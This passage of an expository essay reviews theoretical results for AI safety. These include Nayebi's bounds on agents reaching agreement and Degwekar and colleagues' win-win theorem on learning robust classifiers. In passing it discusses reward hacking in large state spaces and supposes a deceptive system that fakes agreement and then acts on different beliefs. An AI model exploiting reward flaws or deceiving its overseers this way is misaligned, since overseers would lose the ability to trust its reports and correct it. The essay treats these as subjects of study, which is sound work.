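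The proof assumes that as long as two agents disagree, some message will give one of them new information. Without a shared prior, this can fail. Suppose neither Alice nor Rob has any private information about a request, but Alice's prior gives it a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous and Rob's gives it 80 per cent. Neither can say anything that rules out a state for the other, so they will disagree forever. The upper bound therefore seems to need an extra assumption. The general lower bound doesn't have this problem, because its proof uses agents who share a prior.

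Nayebi then considers agents with limited computing power, who can only evaluate scores and draw samples from one another's priors. Each message contains a little random noise. The agents estimate what others would expect by taking samples within samples, which multiplies the work at every step. The time bound is exponential in D when there is no shared prior. Even for two agents with a shared prior, one objective and tolerances of ½, Nayebi's estimate is a number with about 19 trillion digits. But this is an upper bound for one protocol, so it shows only that the protocol is impractical.

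The paper's lower bound for this kind of sampling is more informative. If two priors differ by a small amount ν, the agents need on the order of 1/ν samples to notice. If the difference concerns a single state with a probability of about e^(−D), they need more than 10⁴³ samples when D = 100. Nayebi concludes that "reward hacking", in which a system exploits flaws in its reward, is inevitable in large state spaces. The theorem shows that random samples miss rare states, but not that a system will find those states or gain anything from them. The resulting advice, to concentrate tests on the states that matter most for safety, is good either way.

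### Is agreement the same as alignment?

Two agents can agree about expected scores and still disagree seriously about rare catastrophes. Suppose the score is 0 for a catastrophe and 1 otherwise. If Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million and Rob puts it at one in a hundred, their expected scores differ by slightly less than 0.01. They agree to within ε = 0.01, although Rob thinks a catastrophe is 10,000 times more likely than Alice does. Nayebi suggests studying agreement on measures of risk instead of averages, which would address this.

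The model also assumes that agents report their expectations honestly. A deceptive system could send whatever messages produce agreement and then act on different beliefs. Even honest agents can agree on something false if they share a mistaken prior. A system might also be safe without agreeing with anyone, for example if it obeys a shutdown order it thinks is a mistake.

Nayebi argues that the idealised setting makes the results stronger, because if agreement is hard for perfectly rational agents with perfect channels, it will be at least as hard in practice. This reasoning works for the lower bounds as long as safety requires this kind of agreement, but in practice overseers may accept something weaker.

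The lower bounds on communication would survive P = NP because they allow the agents unlimited computing power. Alice can't calculate Rob's random number, however fast her computer is. The limits on queries would also survive, because no amount of computation can reveal the answer to a query that hasn't been made.

For the same reason, these bounds can't show how long a computation takes. Rob needs to send only one bit to report whether a formula with 300 variables is satisfiable, but working out the answer may take him longer than the age of the universe. A protocol with short messages may therefore be useless in practice. Conversely, a large bound on communication doesn't mean the computation is hard.

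### Results that are useful either way

Some theorems have a useful conclusion whether or not a conjecture is true. In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) show that if one-way functions exist, a robust classifier, which must give the right answer even after an adversary has slightly changed the input, can be fast to run but infeasible to learn.

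The example uses a pseudorandom function F_k. Each input consists of a label bit followed by an encoded message. The message contains a random string x and one extra bit, which is F_k(x) if the label is 0 and the opposite of F_k(x) if the label is 1. An error-correcting code makes the message recoverable even if an eighth of its encoded bits are wrong. A classifier that doesn't need to be robust can read the label bit. If an adversary erases that bit, a classifier with the key k can still decode the message and compare the extra bit with F_k(x). A learner without the key would have to predict F_k, which is infeasible.

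They also prove a converse. If a task has an efficient robust classifier but no efficient learner can find one, an adversary can alter typical inputs from the two classes so that no efficient learner can distinguish them, although the robust classifier still can. Any two sources that differ but that no efficient learner can tell apart yield a one-way function. So either an efficient learner can find a robust classifier, or the task provides new cryptography. If the task has some further natural properties, it even provides a weak form of public-key encryption.

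Degwekar and colleagues would be very surprised if ordinary image recognition turned out to contain a cryptosystem. They therefore suggest, optimistically, that for natural tasks with an efficient robust classifier, a fast way to learn one exists but hasn't been found yet. But their definition counts a task as hard to learn only if a single efficient adversary defeats every efficient learner. If each learner fails against a different adversary, the theorem doesn't apply, and the task could be hard for developers without being useful for cryptography.

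The theorem also doesn't cover tasks for which every robust classifier is slow. Degwekar and colleagues show that such tasks exist by replacing F_k with a truly random function. No efficient program can predict such a function, so this result needs no conjecture and would hold even if P = NP. But no efficient process could generate the examples, so the result may not apply to data that people can collect.

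They also use either LPN or LWE to build examples in which a learner can generate convincing new inputs of both classes but still cannot classify altered ones. Either assumption is enough, so this result would survive if LWE alone failed. Their win-win theorem would survive any of these discoveries, but its two outcomes are not equally good for safety. Developers get a better defence if robust classifiers are learnable. Otherwise, cryptographers get a new one-way function, but the developers still have a classifier that an adversary can fool.
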